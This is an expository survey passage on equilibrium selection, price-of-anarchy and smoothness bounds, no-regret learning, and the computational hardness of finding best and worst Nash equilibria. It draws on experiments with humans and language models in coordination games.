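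Some of the evidence is less favourable. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found coordination rates of 62 to 85 per cent for 25 models across a set of coordination games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which two players wanted to match but preferred different options. People usually took turns, but GPT-4, an older model, chose its own preferred option in every round. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that language models overreacted and kept switching more than people did when players had limited information about what the rest of their group was doing.

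### How much depends on the learning rule

The obvious objection is that the result depends on the learning rule, which an analyst rarely knows. The effect can be large, as in the stag hunt. If play starts at a random pure profile and one player at a time moves to a best reply, the two equilibria are equally likely, the expected total is 7 and the ratio is 1.43. The replicator dynamic gives 1.79, and the potential function gives 2.5. An analyst can therefore support either the optimistic or the pessimistic view by choosing among these rules.

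The equilibrium that play reaches also depends on how successful strategies spread. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a collective loss, and tests which language model would spread if players copied those who earned more. Within a single group, Qwen3-235B wins because it contributes least and so earns more than the other members. Groups then reach the target less often than if each player used a randomly chosen model. In larger populations, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wins when the risk of loss is moderate or high, and groups made up only of this model achieve the optimum. When the risk is low, Qwen3-235B wins both within a single group and in larger populations.

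Even if the rule players follow is known, play may take too long to reach the equilibrium that the rule predicts. In a population of 30 stag hunters who each err 1 per cent of the time, the 11 simultaneous mistakes needed to make Hare the better choice occur about once in 200 trillion rounds, so the prediction that the population will hunt hare "in the long run" is correct but useless. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows that convergence can be slow even when it doesn't depend on rare mistakes. Under a standard family of rules that favour strategies with high total past payoffs, the number of rounds needed to get close to an equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of strategies, even in games with two players and a potential function. This happens because a new strategy has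 to outweigh an ever longer history before players adopt it. Under fictitious play, in which everyone chooses the best reply to the others' past behaviour, the number of rounds can be doubly exponential in the number of players.

In small games, the choice of rule may matter less than these examples suggest. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, compared five quite different learning algorithms in repeated games with two players and two actions each. In games where both players agreed on the best outcome, every algorithm came within 5 per cent of the highest possible welfare in 95 to 99 per cent of plays. In games where they disagreed, the algorithms did so in 69 to 72 per cent of plays. Results varied far more between the two kinds of game than between the algorithms. However, many of the games where players agree are easy, because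 the best outcome is also the only equilibrium.

### When the optimist or the pessimist is right

The better equilibrium is worth trying only if each player is confident enough that the others will try it too. In the minimum-effort game, a player in a pair needs to be just over 50 per cent sure of the other, and most fixed pairs reached the best equilibrium. A player in a group of 15 needs to be 95 per cent sure of each of the others, and every large group ended up with the lowest possible minimum. The evidence supports expecting the worst equilibrium in large groups of strangers who can't communicate and whose results depend on the least cooperative member. It supports expecting the best in small groups that play together repeatedly, and in larger ones if everyone can announce their intentions or newcomers join a group that already does well. Copies of the same language model also seem likely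 to reach the best equilibrium when they all need to do the same thing.

Both sides are wrong in two cases. If players disagree about which equilibrium is best, they may alternate between equilibria or keep missing them. If they need to act differently but all reason alike, they can do worse than at any equilibrium.

The size of the price of anarchy is a poor guide to which side is right. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) compared three stag hunts in which the risky choice was worthwhile only if the other player made it with a probability above 80 per cent. Each player earned 45 at the better equilibrium in all three games, but 40, 20 or 12 at the worse one, so the price of anarchy was 1.125, 2.25 or 3.75. The incentives in each game are a fixed multiple of those in the others, so the basins of attraction under the replicator dynamic are identical. But people reached the better equilibrium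 more often in the games where a wrong choice reduced their earnings less, which were also those with a higher price of anarchy.

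## Whether the guarantees survive when players are not in equilibrium

Players may take a very long time to reach an equilibrium, and some never do. A bound on the worst equilibrium is of little use then unless it also covers play outside equilibrium. Roughgarden showed that many known bounds do, because their proofs use the equilibrium assumption only once, in a form that many other kinds of play also satisfy.

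### Smooth games

Let $C_i(s)$ be player *i*'s cost at profile *s*, and *C*(*s*) the total. Suppose each player considers switching alone to their strategy in another profile *s*\*, such as the optimum, while everyone else stays at *s*. Player *i* would then pay $C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i})$, where $s_{-i}$ stands for the other players' strategies in *s*. Let $H(s, s^*)$ be the sum of these hypothetical costs over all players. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, for some λ > 0 and μ < 1, if

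$$H(s, s^*) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s)$$

for all profiles *s* and *s*\*. The condition limits how badly the other players' current choices can spoil the strategies that would be good at the optimum.

If *s* is a pure Nash equilibrium and *s*\* is the optimum, then

$$\begin{aligned} C(s) &= \sum_i C_i(s) \\ &\le H(s, s^*) \\ &\le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s). \end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of total cost, the second holds because nobody gains by switching alone, and the third follows from smoothness. Subtracting μ*C*(*s*) from both sides and dividing by 1 − μ bounds the equilibrium's total cost by λ/(1 − μ) times the optimal cost.

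Only the second line uses the equilibrium assumption, and it requires only that no player gain by switching to their strategy in the optimum. The third line holds at every strategy profile.

Several earlier proofs have this form. The 4/3 theorem for very large numbers of drivers uses λ = 1 and μ = 1/4. The bound of *k* for players who share the cost of a network uses λ = *k* and μ = 0. When payoffs are gains, the inequality reverses, μ changes sign, and the price of anarchy is at most (1 + μ)/λ. Valid utility games are (1, 1)-smooth, which gives the known bound of 2.

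### The 5/2 bound for affine delays

Now take a finite number of drivers on roads with affine delays, so that road *e* takes $a_e x + b_e$ when *x* drivers use it. Let $x_e$ be the number of drivers on the road at *s* and $x^*_e$ the number at *s*\*. A driver who switches alone to their route in *s*\* meets at most $x_e + 1$ drivers on each road, including themselves. Therefore

$$H(s, s^*) \le \sum_e x^*_e \big(a_e (x_e + 1) + b_e\big).$$

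To bound the part that depends on traffic, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias used the fact that

$$y(z+1) \le \tfrac53 y^2 + \tfrac13 z^2$$

for all non-negative whole numbers *y* and *z*. To check it, multiply by 3 and move everything to one side, which leaves $z^2 - 3yz + 5y^2 - 3y \ge 0$ to prove.

- If *y* = 0, the left-hand side is *z*².
- If *y* = 1, it is (*z* − 1)(*z* − 2), which is negative only between 1 and 2, where there are no whole numbers.
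- If *y* is 2 or more, its lowest value over all *z* is *y*(11*y*/4 − 3), which is positive.

Setting $y = x^*_e$ and $z = x_e$ bounds the traffic-dependent part of each road's delay. The fixed part, $b_e x^*_e$, is at most 5/3 of itself. Adding these bounds over all roads shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so its price of anarchy is at most (5/3) ÷ (2/3) = 5/2.

Three players and six roads are enough to reach this bound. Each road takes as many units of time as it has users, and each player has two plans:

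| Player | Two-road plan | Three-road plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u1, v1 | u2, v2, v3 |
| 2 | u2, v2 | u3, v3, v1 |
| 3 | u3, v3 | u1, v1, v2 |

If everyone chooses the two-road plan, each road has one user and the total cost is 6. If everyone chooses the three-road plan, each u road has one user and each v road has two, so each player's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and the total is 15. A player who switched alone would share a u road with one other player and a v road with two others, for a cost of 2 + 3 = 5. This is no improvement, so everyone choosing the three-road plan is an equilibrium. Its total cost is 5/2 times the optimum.

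*Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games* (2017) cites a proof that the ratio can come arbitrarily close to its worst case of 5/2 even if all drivers travel between the same two points and so have the same options.

### Players who keep learning

The three-line proof also works for a coarse correlated equilibrium if every cost is replaced with its expected value. At such an equilibrium, no player can lower their expected cost by switching to a fixed strategy, including their strategy in the optimum. The bound therefore also covers mixed and correlated equilibria, which are special cases.

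It also covers players who repeat the game and learn. Let $r_i$ be player *i*'s average regret, the amount by which the player's average cost per round exceeds what the best fixed strategy would have cost. Averaging the three lines over all rounds gives

$$\text{average total cost} \le \frac{\lambda\, C(s^*) + \sum_i r_i}{1 - \mu}.$$

In the game with six roads, suppose each of the three players has an average cost per round that is 0.1 higher than it would have been with their best fixed strategy. Their average total cost is then at most (10 + 0.3) ÷ (2/3) = 15.45, compared with 15 at the worst equilibrium. As the regrets approach zero, this bound approaches 15.

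Players can make their regret vanish by using standard learning algorithms, without knowing each other's payoffs. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reviews how vanishing regret relates to equilibrium. If all players have vanishing regret, the record of their play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. It approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria if they also have vanishing *swap* regret, which means that no player would have done better by replacing every use of one strategy with another. In both cases, the players' choices may keep changing forever.

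*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) suggests using the price of anarchy to diagnose AI systems that learn independently. If the learners fall short of the optimum by more than the price of anarchy, something is wrong with the learning. A smaller shortfall may still come from poor learning, since the equilibria of a particular game can be much better than the worst case for its class.

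Roughgarden proved that, for congestion games, the best smoothness bound is no weaker than the best bound for pure equilibria alone, even though it covers many more kinds of play. For any set of allowed delay functions, it equals the worst ratio at a pure equilibrium of any game in the class, or the limit of such ratios if no game attains it.

Recent papers apply the method to new settings. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that a game in which players choose ranking algorithms is (1, 1)-smooth under a condition that the most widely used models of rankings satisfy, so the game's welfare bound extends to no-regret play. *The power of mediators* (2025) considers valid utility games whose players have private information. If each player's information is independent of the others', the bound of 2 still holds for coarse correlated equilibria. It also holds if players report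 their information to a mediator who then advises them. *Prediction-Aware Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adapts smoothness to games that change over time and whose players use predictions about the current conditions.

### Approximate equilibria and best replies

The same formula covers players who stop looking for improvements once the remaining gains are small. If none of *k* players can save more than ε by switching alone, ε replaces each player's regret in the formula, and the total cost exceeds the usual bound by at most *k*ε/(1 − μ).

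Roughgarden measures the tolerance as a percentage instead. If no player's cost is more than 1 + ε times what it would be after a switch, the ratio is at most

$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon)\lambda}{1 - \mu(1+\varepsilon)},$$

which is 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε) for affine delays. The guarantee weakens slowly at first, from 2.5 to 2.89 for a tolerance of 10 per cent, but it reaches 5 at 50 per cent and 10 at 100 per cent. At 200 per cent these values of λ and μ give no bound at all, though others still do. *On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy* (2014) credits Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis with exact bounds for approximate equilibria when delays are polynomials.

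Smoothness alone doesn't bound the welfare loss when players always best-respond to the current profile, because they can have high regret. As a result, their play can end up with only 1/*n* of the optimal welfare in some valid utility games, whereas no-regret learners would get at least half on average.

Best replies work better in congestion games if the player with the most to gain always moves next. While the total cost is well above the smoothness bound, the players' possible savings add up to a substantial share of that cost. The move with the largest saving then reduces the potential function by at least a fixed percentage, which can't happen many times before the potential reaches its minimum. Roughgarden shows that the number of rounds with such a high cost grows only polynomially with the number of players, even in games where reaching an equilibrium takes exponentially many moves.

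### Why a good best equilibrium gives no such guarantee

The price of stability has no similar extension. Counting more outcomes can only improve the best one, so the ratio stays the same or falls, but this gives no guarantee about the outcome that players reach.

In the earlier example, *k* players can share an edge that costs 1 or one that costs *k*. The price of stability is 1, but if all the players start on the expensive edge and stay there, no player ever has regret, and together they pay *k* times the optimum in every round.

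In the example where four players leave a shared path one by one, a small tolerance lowers the price of stability from 2.06 to 1. When all four share the path, only Player 4 could save anything by leaving, and the saving is 0.0025. If players ignore savings that small, sharing becomes an approximate equilibrium. But the players would also stay on their separate paths if they started there, so the lower ratio doesn't guarantee them any savings.

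A general proof for the best equilibrium is also hard to find. The smoothness proof uses the fact that no player gains by switching alone, which is true of every equilibrium. Knowing that an equilibrium is the best one doesn't provide another inequality of this kind. Roughgarden notes that most proofs about the price of stability use the potential minimiser instead, and suggests that a more general theory of potential minimisers may be possible.

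### Games where smoothness gives a weak bound or none

Some bounds hold only at pure equilibria. Suppose a finite number of players each choose one link from the same set of parallel links, and the links have affine delays. The total delay at any pure equilibrium is then at most 4/3 of the optimum. But if two players each choose at random between two identical links, where a link's delay equals the number of players on it, they are at a mixed equilibrium with an expected total delay of 1.5 times the optimum. A smoothness proof therefore cannot give 4/3 for these games, because any bound proved that way also holds for mixed equilibria.

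In other games, smoothness gives no finite bound. In many models of network formation, each player pays for links to others and has an infinite cost if the network is disconnected. The network may be connected both at an equilibrium and at the optimum, yet become disconnected when one player switches from their equilibrium links to their optimum links. The left-hand side of the smoothness condition is then infinite. Researchers have still found good bounds for the pure equilibria of such games by considering switches that depend on what the other players are doing.

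Sometimes there is no guarantee to extend beyond equilibrium, because the price of anarchy is unbounded. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* gives a computer-checked proof of this for games in which players have private preferences and their costs rise when their choices overlap. For any number *K*, some game of this kind has an equilibrium whose cost is more than *K* times the optimum.

A different problem arises when a designer gives automated agents objectives that don't add up to the system's cost. The first line of the proof then fails. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* repairs it by changing the condition to

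$$\sum_i J_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) - \sum_i J_i(s) + C(s) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s),$$

where $J_i$ is the cost that agent *i* tries to minimise. At an equilibrium, the first sum is at least as large as the second, so *C*(*s*) is at most the left-hand side and the bound of λ/(1 − μ) follows as before. Unlike the original bound, this one doesn't change if the designer adds a constant to an agent's objective, which has no effect on the agent's behaviour.

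The 5/2 bound also depends on the fixed part of each delay being nonnegative. Piliouras and colleagues point out that realistic delays can violate this condition. Suppose a machine takes 1 second for a single job and 2 more for each additional job, because it has to cool down between jobs. With *x* jobs, the delay is 2*x* − 1, which is positive whenever anyone uses the machine but has a fixed part of −1. If all delays are multiples of this one, the game is (13/5, 2/5)-smooth and the bound rises to 13/3.

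If the fixed part of a delay can be any negative number that keeps the delay positive when someone uses the resource, the price of anarchy has no limit. In Piliouras and colleagues' example, two players each choose A or B. If the first chooses A and the second B, each has a delay of *w*. If they swap choices, each has a delay of 1, and if they match, each has a delay of *w* + 1. Both outcomes in which the players choose differently are equilibria, so the price of anarchy is *w*, which can be arbitrarily large.

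### Whether learners would stay at the worst case

Piliouras and colleagues also question whether the equilibria behind the 5/2 bound matter in practice. In the game with six roads, a player's two plans have the same delay if both other players choose their three-road plans. The three-road plan's delay is 2 higher if one of the others chooses a two-road plan, and 4 higher if both do, so it is never better and usually worse. The bad equilibrium has the highest potential of any profile, and if players adjust gradually, they move away from it unless they start exactly there. Small changes to the delays can make it stable, but players then reach it from only a tiny share of starting points.

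This makes 5/2 a poor forecast of most learners' costs, but the guarantee isn't wrong, since players who start at the bad equilibrium and never move have no regret.

Low regret doesn't ensure sensible play either. For some smooth games, Piliouras and colleagues constructed no-regret algorithms that make every player choose a strictly dominated strategy in every round. The welfare bound still holds because it limits the group's total loss and does not require each choice to be reasonable. They designed the algorithms to behave this way, so the result is little evidence of how often ordinary learners would.

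Their most serious example concerns learners who react too strongly. A large population of drivers chooses between two identical roads, each of which takes $x^p$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. The only equilibrium is an even split, which is also optimal. But under a standard learning rule with large steps, nearly everyone switches roads in each round, and the average cost approaches $2^p$ times the optimum. For $p = 4$ the factor is 16, although the price of anarchy for polynomials of degree four is only 2.151.

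The smoothness bound doesn't apply here because these drivers have high regret. In the extreme case, they each incur a cost of 1 in every round, but a driver who always took the same road would find it empty half the time and have an average cost of only 1/2. So for the guarantee to hold, a standard learning algorithm must also take steps small enough to keep regret low. Piliouras and colleagues argue that choosing such steps may require information about the whole system that individual players don't have.

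### When some agents cannot see the others

If some players in a valid utility game act arbitrarily while the rational players each do the best they can, smoothness implies that welfare is still at least half of what the rational players could achieve on their own. But this benchmark leaves out what the other players could have contributed, which may be most of the possible welfare.

*The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* bounds how much welfare a group can lose when some agents cannot see the others. Each agent picks one resource from its own list, and welfare is the total value of the resources that at least one agent picks. An agent's payoff is the value it adds to what the others have picked. If all agents can see one another, the price of anarchy is at most 2. A compromised agent sees nobody, so it picks the most valuable resource on its list. With *k* compromised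 agents, the bound is *k* + 1.

Suppose there are ten compromised agents and one normal agent. All eleven can pick a shared resource worth 1, which is the normal agent's only option. Each compromised agent can also pick a resource of its own that is worth 0.99. They all pick the shared resource, so welfare is 1, while the optimum is 1 + 10 × 0.99 = 10.9.

This outcome is fragile because each compromised agent prefers the shared resource by only 0.01. Raising the value of each private resource by that amount would make the optimum an equilibrium. The paper defines a game's distance *D* as the smallest total increase in resource values that has this effect, which is 0.1 here. It proves that the price of anarchy is at most the larger of 2 and *k* + 1 − *D*, so the guarantee can be very poor only in games close to one with an optimal equilibrium.

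A little randomness in agents' choices can raise welfare. In one simulated game, compromised agents that nearly always chose what looked best achieved about 9 per cent of the optimal welfare. When they chose more randomly, they often picked their own resources instead, and welfare rose to about 46 per cent. With still more randomness, welfare fell again because agents wasted choices on worthless resources.

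In *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, Singh and Brown (2026) asked whether better-designed payoffs could prevent the loss. They studied pure equilibria in a broader class of coverage games, in which an agent may pick several resources at once. If all agents can see one another, the best design guarantees a price of anarchy of about 1.58. If even one agent can't see one other agent, no design can guarantee less than 2. With *k* agents that see no other agent, the lowest possible guarantee is *k* + 1, or the total number of agents if that is smaller.

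However, the loss depends on which observations are missing. If at least one agent in every pair can see the other, rewarding agents for the value they add keeps the bound at 2, however many observations are missing. A designer who can't keep every communication link working should therefore try to keep each pair connected in at least one direction.

Wesley and Brown (2026) found that such losses were uncommon in their simulations in *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*. They generated 18,000 random coverage problems with two to six agents, then removed observations one at a time to produce more than 270,000 problems. Even under the worst order of moves, best-reply play ended at half of the optimum or less in only about 3.9 per cent of these problems.

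They also found that missing observations can leave a game without any pure equilibrium. Suppose three agents choose between two resources, and each can see only the next agent in a circle. Each wants the resource that the agent it sees has not picked. Three agents can't all succeed, so someone always wants to switch and play never settles. But after every move, the agent that moved and the one it sees hold different resources, so both resources are in use and welfare is optimal.

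## Whether the best and worst equilibrium can be computed

Bounds for a class of games can be far from the values in a particular game, so an analyst may want to calculate that game's best and worst equilibrium welfare directly. This is easy for pure equilibria if the game is given as a payoff table. A computer checks each cell for profitable deviations and takes the highest and lowest total payoffs among the cells that have none. Mixed equilibria are harder to find because players can choose from infinitely many probabilities. Some games also have too many strategies or players to write out the table.

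### Trying every pair of supports

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions with positive probability. For a two-player game, support enumeration goes through all pairs of supports and looks for equilibria that use exactly those actions. All actions in a player's support must have the same expected payoff, and no action outside it may have a higher one.

Take the three-action game again:

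| | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **A** | 6, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player has seven possible supports, which makes 49 pairs.

1. A earns more than C unless the other player always chooses B, and then B is the only best reply. No equilibrium support therefore contains both A and C, which leaves five supports per player and 25 pairs.
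2. Against a player who always chooses the same action, there is only one best reply. So either both players mix or neither does. Among the nine pure pairs, only (A,A) and (B,B) are equilibria.
3. If both players mix C and B, the two actions earn the same when the other player chooses C with probability 1/6. Each then earns 5/6, but A would earn 6 × 1/6 = 1, so this is not an equilibrium.
4. If one player mixes C and B while the other mixes A and B, C earns nothing and B earns something, so the first player would drop C.
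5. If both mix A and B, the only solution is the mixed equilibrium from earlier, where each player chooses A with probability 1/5.

The search has therefore found all three equilibria, with totals of 8, 2 and 1.6.

In some games, one pair of supports has infinitely many equilibria, but the highest and lowest total payoffs among them are still easy to find. At an equilibrium, each action in the first player's support earns that player's equilibrium payoff, so the payoff is a linear function of the second player's probabilities. Likewise, the second player's payoff is linear in the first player's probabilities. The total is therefore linear too, and a linear program (a standard method for maximising or minimising a linear function under linear constraints) can find both extremes.

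The difficulty is the number of pairs of supports, which is about a million for two players with 10 actions each and about 1.1 trillion with 20 actions each.

### Letting a solver choose the supports

A mixed-integer program avoids listing the pairs one by one. *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2020) restates a version for two players that Sandholm, Gilpin and Conitzer published in 2005. It gives each action a probability *p*, a regret *r* and a yes-or-no variable *z*. The regret is the difference between the player's best available payoff *v* and what the action earns. With *z* = 1 meaning that the player may use the action, the main constraints are

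$$p \le z, \qquad 0 \le r \le (1 - z)\,D,$$

where *D* is the difference between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. If *z* is 1, the regret must be zero, so the action is a best reply. If *z* is 0, the player can't use it. The solutions are exactly the game's equilibria.

The original program has no objective and stops at the first equilibrium it finds. At an equilibrium, welfare is the sum of the two players' values of *v*, so maximising this sum gives the best equilibrium and minimising it gives the worst.

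If two players have 20 actions each, the program has 40 yes-or-no variables. The solver fixes a few of them, lets the rest take fractional values, and calculates the highest total payoff that the relaxed constraints allow. If that is below the total payoff of an equilibrium it has already found, it can discard every pair of supports that fits the fixed values. This often saves a lot of work, but in the worst case the solver still has to examine exponentially many combinations.

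### Pure equilibria in games too large for a table

In some games each player has to solve an optimisation problem, such as choosing which of 100 items to pack in a limited space, and may have an enormous number of strategies. *The ZERO Regrets Algorithm* (Dragotto and Scatamacchia, 2021) presents a way to find the best pure equilibrium of such games without listing the strategies.

Their example has two players who can each pack one of two items:

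| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Item 1** | 2, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Item 2** | 1, 4 | 7, 1 |

The algorithm first maximizes the total without any incentive constraints and gets 8. Suppose it picks the profile where the first player packs item 1 and the second packs item 2. It then calculates each player's best reply and finds that the second player would get 3 instead of 2 by packing item 1. So it adds the constraint that the second player must get at least what item 1 would give against the first player's choice. This rules out both profiles with a total of 8.

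The highest remaining total is 5. If both players pack item 1, neither gains by switching, so this is the best pure equilibrium and the price of stability is 8/5. The total is also 5 if the first player packs item 2 and the second packs item 1. If the solver had returned that outcome instead, the first player would have gained by switching, and a second constraint would have ruled it out.

Dragotto and Scatamacchia compare the algorithm to a central authority that makes proposals until all players accept one. Every pure equilibrium satisfies every constraint that the algorithm adds, so the first accepted proposal is the best pure equilibrium. If the solver runs out of time, the total welfare of its latest proposal is still an upper bound on the best pure equilibrium welfare. The algorithm also accepts other objectives, so it can find the worst pure equilibrium by minimising total welfare.

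Dragotto and Scatamacchia tested the algorithm on several kinds of game, with a time limit of an hour for facility location and half an hour for the others:

| Game | Players | Size | Solved in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing items | 2 | 25 to 100 items | 34 of 36 |
| Packing items | 3 | 25 to 100 items | 26 of 36 |
| Sharing the cost of a network | 3 | 50 to 500 nodes | 27 of 30 |
| Locating and designing shops | 2 or 3 | 50 locations, 50 customers | 62 of 64 |

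A game counts as solved if the algorithm found the best pure equilibrium or proved that none exists. In one facility-location game, the algorithm took 27 minutes, while an earlier one that also considers mixed equilibria took 45 hours. In the packing game, just checking whether a profile is an equilibrium means solving a hard packing problem for each player, and deciding whether any pure equilibrium exists is in a class of problems that researchers believe to be harder than NP.

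### Mixed equilibria with three or more players

With three or more players, an action's expected payoff contains products of the other players' probabilities. This makes the constraints of the mixed-integer program nonlinear, and solvers become much slower.

*Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer, 2025) drops the yes-or-no variables. At an equilibrium, every action has either zero probability or zero regret, so the product of the two is zero. The paper's program minimises the largest of these products over all players and actions. It divides the space of possible probabilities into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the minimum in each box. If the bound is above zero, the box contains no equilibrium and the program can discard it. Otherwise, the program divides the box further. A fast local search supplies a good starting point,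 which lets the program discard many boxes early.

The new method found an equilibrium in all 96 test games, which had up to six players and six actions each. A game of the largest size has 46,656 pure profiles. Two earlier methods that also guarantee an answer reached the one-hour time limit in 77 and 76 of the games.

These results concern finding *one* equilibrium, which is easier than finding the best one. The search for one equilibrium can stop as soon as the largest product reaches zero, but a search for the best must also show that none of the remaining boxes contains a better one. Černý and colleagues note that solver-based methods can include welfare as an objective. When they tested whether adding an objective would speed up the search, it did for random games but had no consistent effect on the 96 test games.

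Stopping early gives an approximate equilibrium with a known error. If the largest product is 0.001 and no player has more than six actions, nobody can gain more than 0.006 by deviating. However, the welfare of an approximate equilibrium may be far from that of any exact one, so the error in the best or worst value may be large even when the possible gain from deviating is small.

### A bracket from correlated equilibria

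A much faster calculation gives limits on both values. A correlated equilibrium assigns a probability *x* to every pure profile. For each pair of actions *a* and *b*, the first player must not gain by playing *b* when the mediator recommends *a*:

$$\sum_{t} x(a,t)\,\big(u_1(a,t) - u_1(b,t)\big) \ge 0,$$

where *t* runs over the other players' actions. The other players have similar constraints. *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011) points out that these constraints are linear in the probabilities. Total welfare is linear too, so a linear program finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare, and minimising instead finds the one with the lowest.

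Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so these two totals bracket the Nash values:

$$\text{lowest correlated} \le \text{worst Nash} \le \text{best Nash} \le \text{highest correlated}.$$

For two players with 100 actions each, the program has 10,000 probabilities and 19,800 incentive constraints, which is routine for a modern solver. Support enumeration would have to check about 10<sup>60</sup> pairs of supports.

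In the three-action game the bracket runs from 1.6 to 8, which are the exact Nash values. In the game of Chicken where a mediator could raise the total to 10.5, the bracket runs from 7.2 to 10.5, while the Nash totals lie between 9 and 9.33. The bracket's width varies between games, but a narrow one can make it unnecessary to search for Nash equilibria.

Coarse correlated equilibria require even fewer constraints, just 200 in the game where each player has 100 actions. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024) notes that a linear program of polynomial size can also find the best one. The resulting bracket is at least as wide as the one from correlated equilibria, because every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

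This shortcut doesn't work for Nash equilibria because each player must randomise independently. The probability of a profile must therefore be the product of the players' own probabilities, which is not a linear condition.

The linear program needs the full payoff table. Fifty players with two actions each have more than 10<sup>15</sup> pure profiles, so a game with a short description can still produce a program too large to solve. Other methods can still find the best correlated equilibrium in some of these games, such as those with few actions where payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action. In many other classes, finding the best one is NP-hard. For congestion games, a smoothness bound can replace one end of the bracket, since it limits the cost of every coarse correlated equilibrium without any computation.

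### Why the best equilibrium is hard to find

Gilboa and Zemel, in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (1989), studied, for example, whether a game has an equilibrium where every player gets at least a given payoff *r*. They proved that an algorithm can answer this in polynomial time for correlated equilibria, but that the question is NP-hard for Nash equilibria. A polynomial-time algorithm for the Nash version would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

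*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) gave a simpler proof that covers many such questions at once. The proof starts from satisfiability, the standard NP-hard problem. A formula has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "*x* is true or *y* is false". Each alternative in a clause is called a literal. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies all the clauses.

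They turn the formula into a game in which two players each pick a literal, a variable, a clause or a default action *f*. The table shows a player's payoff for each choice:

| Own choice | Other picks a literal | Other picks a variable or clause | Other picks *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1, or −2 if it is the opposite literal | −2 | −2 |
| Variable | 2, or 2 − *n* if the literal concerns that variable | −2 | −2 |
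| Clause | 2, or 2 − *n* if the literal is in that clause | −2 | −2 |
| *f* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula, and both players choose uniformly at random among its *n* literals. Each earns 1. A player who switches to a variable earns 2 − *n* with probability 1/*n* and 2 otherwise, which averages 1. A player who switches to a clause earns at most 1 on average, because the clause contains at least one of the *n* literals. A player who switches to the default action earns 1. Neither player gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

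If the assignment leaves a clause unsatisfied, a player can switch to that clause and earn 2, because the other player never picks a literal in it. The option to pick variables stops players from avoiding a variable, because a player earns more than 1 by picking one that the other uses too rarely. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the only other equilibrium is for both players to pick *f*, which gives each a payoff of 0.

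The best equilibrium total is therefore 2 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't. The optimum is 2 in both cases. Even deciding whether the game has an optimal equilibrium is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether its best and worst equilibrium totals differ.

Even a rough approximation of the best equilibrium welfare is hard to compute. A player's incentives stay the same if we add to their payoff an amount that depends only on what the *other* player does. For *n* ≥ 4, such additions can remove all negative payoffs, so that each player earns *n* − 1 at the equilibria that come from satisfying assignments and 0 by picking anything but *f* against *f*. The payoff at (*f*,*f*) can then be any positive number. If it is small enough, an algorithm that guaranteed even one per cent of the best equilibrium welfare could decide satisfiability. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *New Complexity Results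 about Nash Equilibria*, state the general result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the maximum of certain equilibrium properties.

The construction also shows why listing all equilibria is infeasible in general. A formula with 30 variables and no clauses has 2<sup>30</sup> satisfying assignments, so the corresponding game has more than a billion equilibria, even though each player has only 91 actions.

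### The worst equilibrium and games with more players

A small change to the version without negative payoffs gives the same result for the worst equilibrium. Each player now earns *M* at (*f*,*f*), where *M* is greater than *n* − 1. The equilibria stay the same because *f* was already the only best reply to *f*. But any equilibrium that comes from a satisfying assignment is now worse than (*f*,*f*), so the worst total is 2(*n* − 1) if the formula is satisfiable and 2*M* if it isn't.

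With *M* = 1,000(*n* − 1), the price of anarchy is 1,000 if the formula is satisfiable and 1 if it isn't. Deciding which of these values a given game has is therefore NP-hard. Researchers have still proved tight bounds for whole classes of games. Their proofs use inequalities that hold at every equilibrium, so they don't require finding the worst one.

The problem is at least as hard with more players, and probably harder, because any two-player game can be given a third player whose choice affects nobody. For two players, a linear program can check whether a good equilibrium exists with given supports. With three players, the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational even if all payoffs are whole numbers. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, credit Garg and colleagues and Bilò and Mavronicolas with showing that such questions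 are ETR-complete for games with many players, meaning they are as hard as deciding whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

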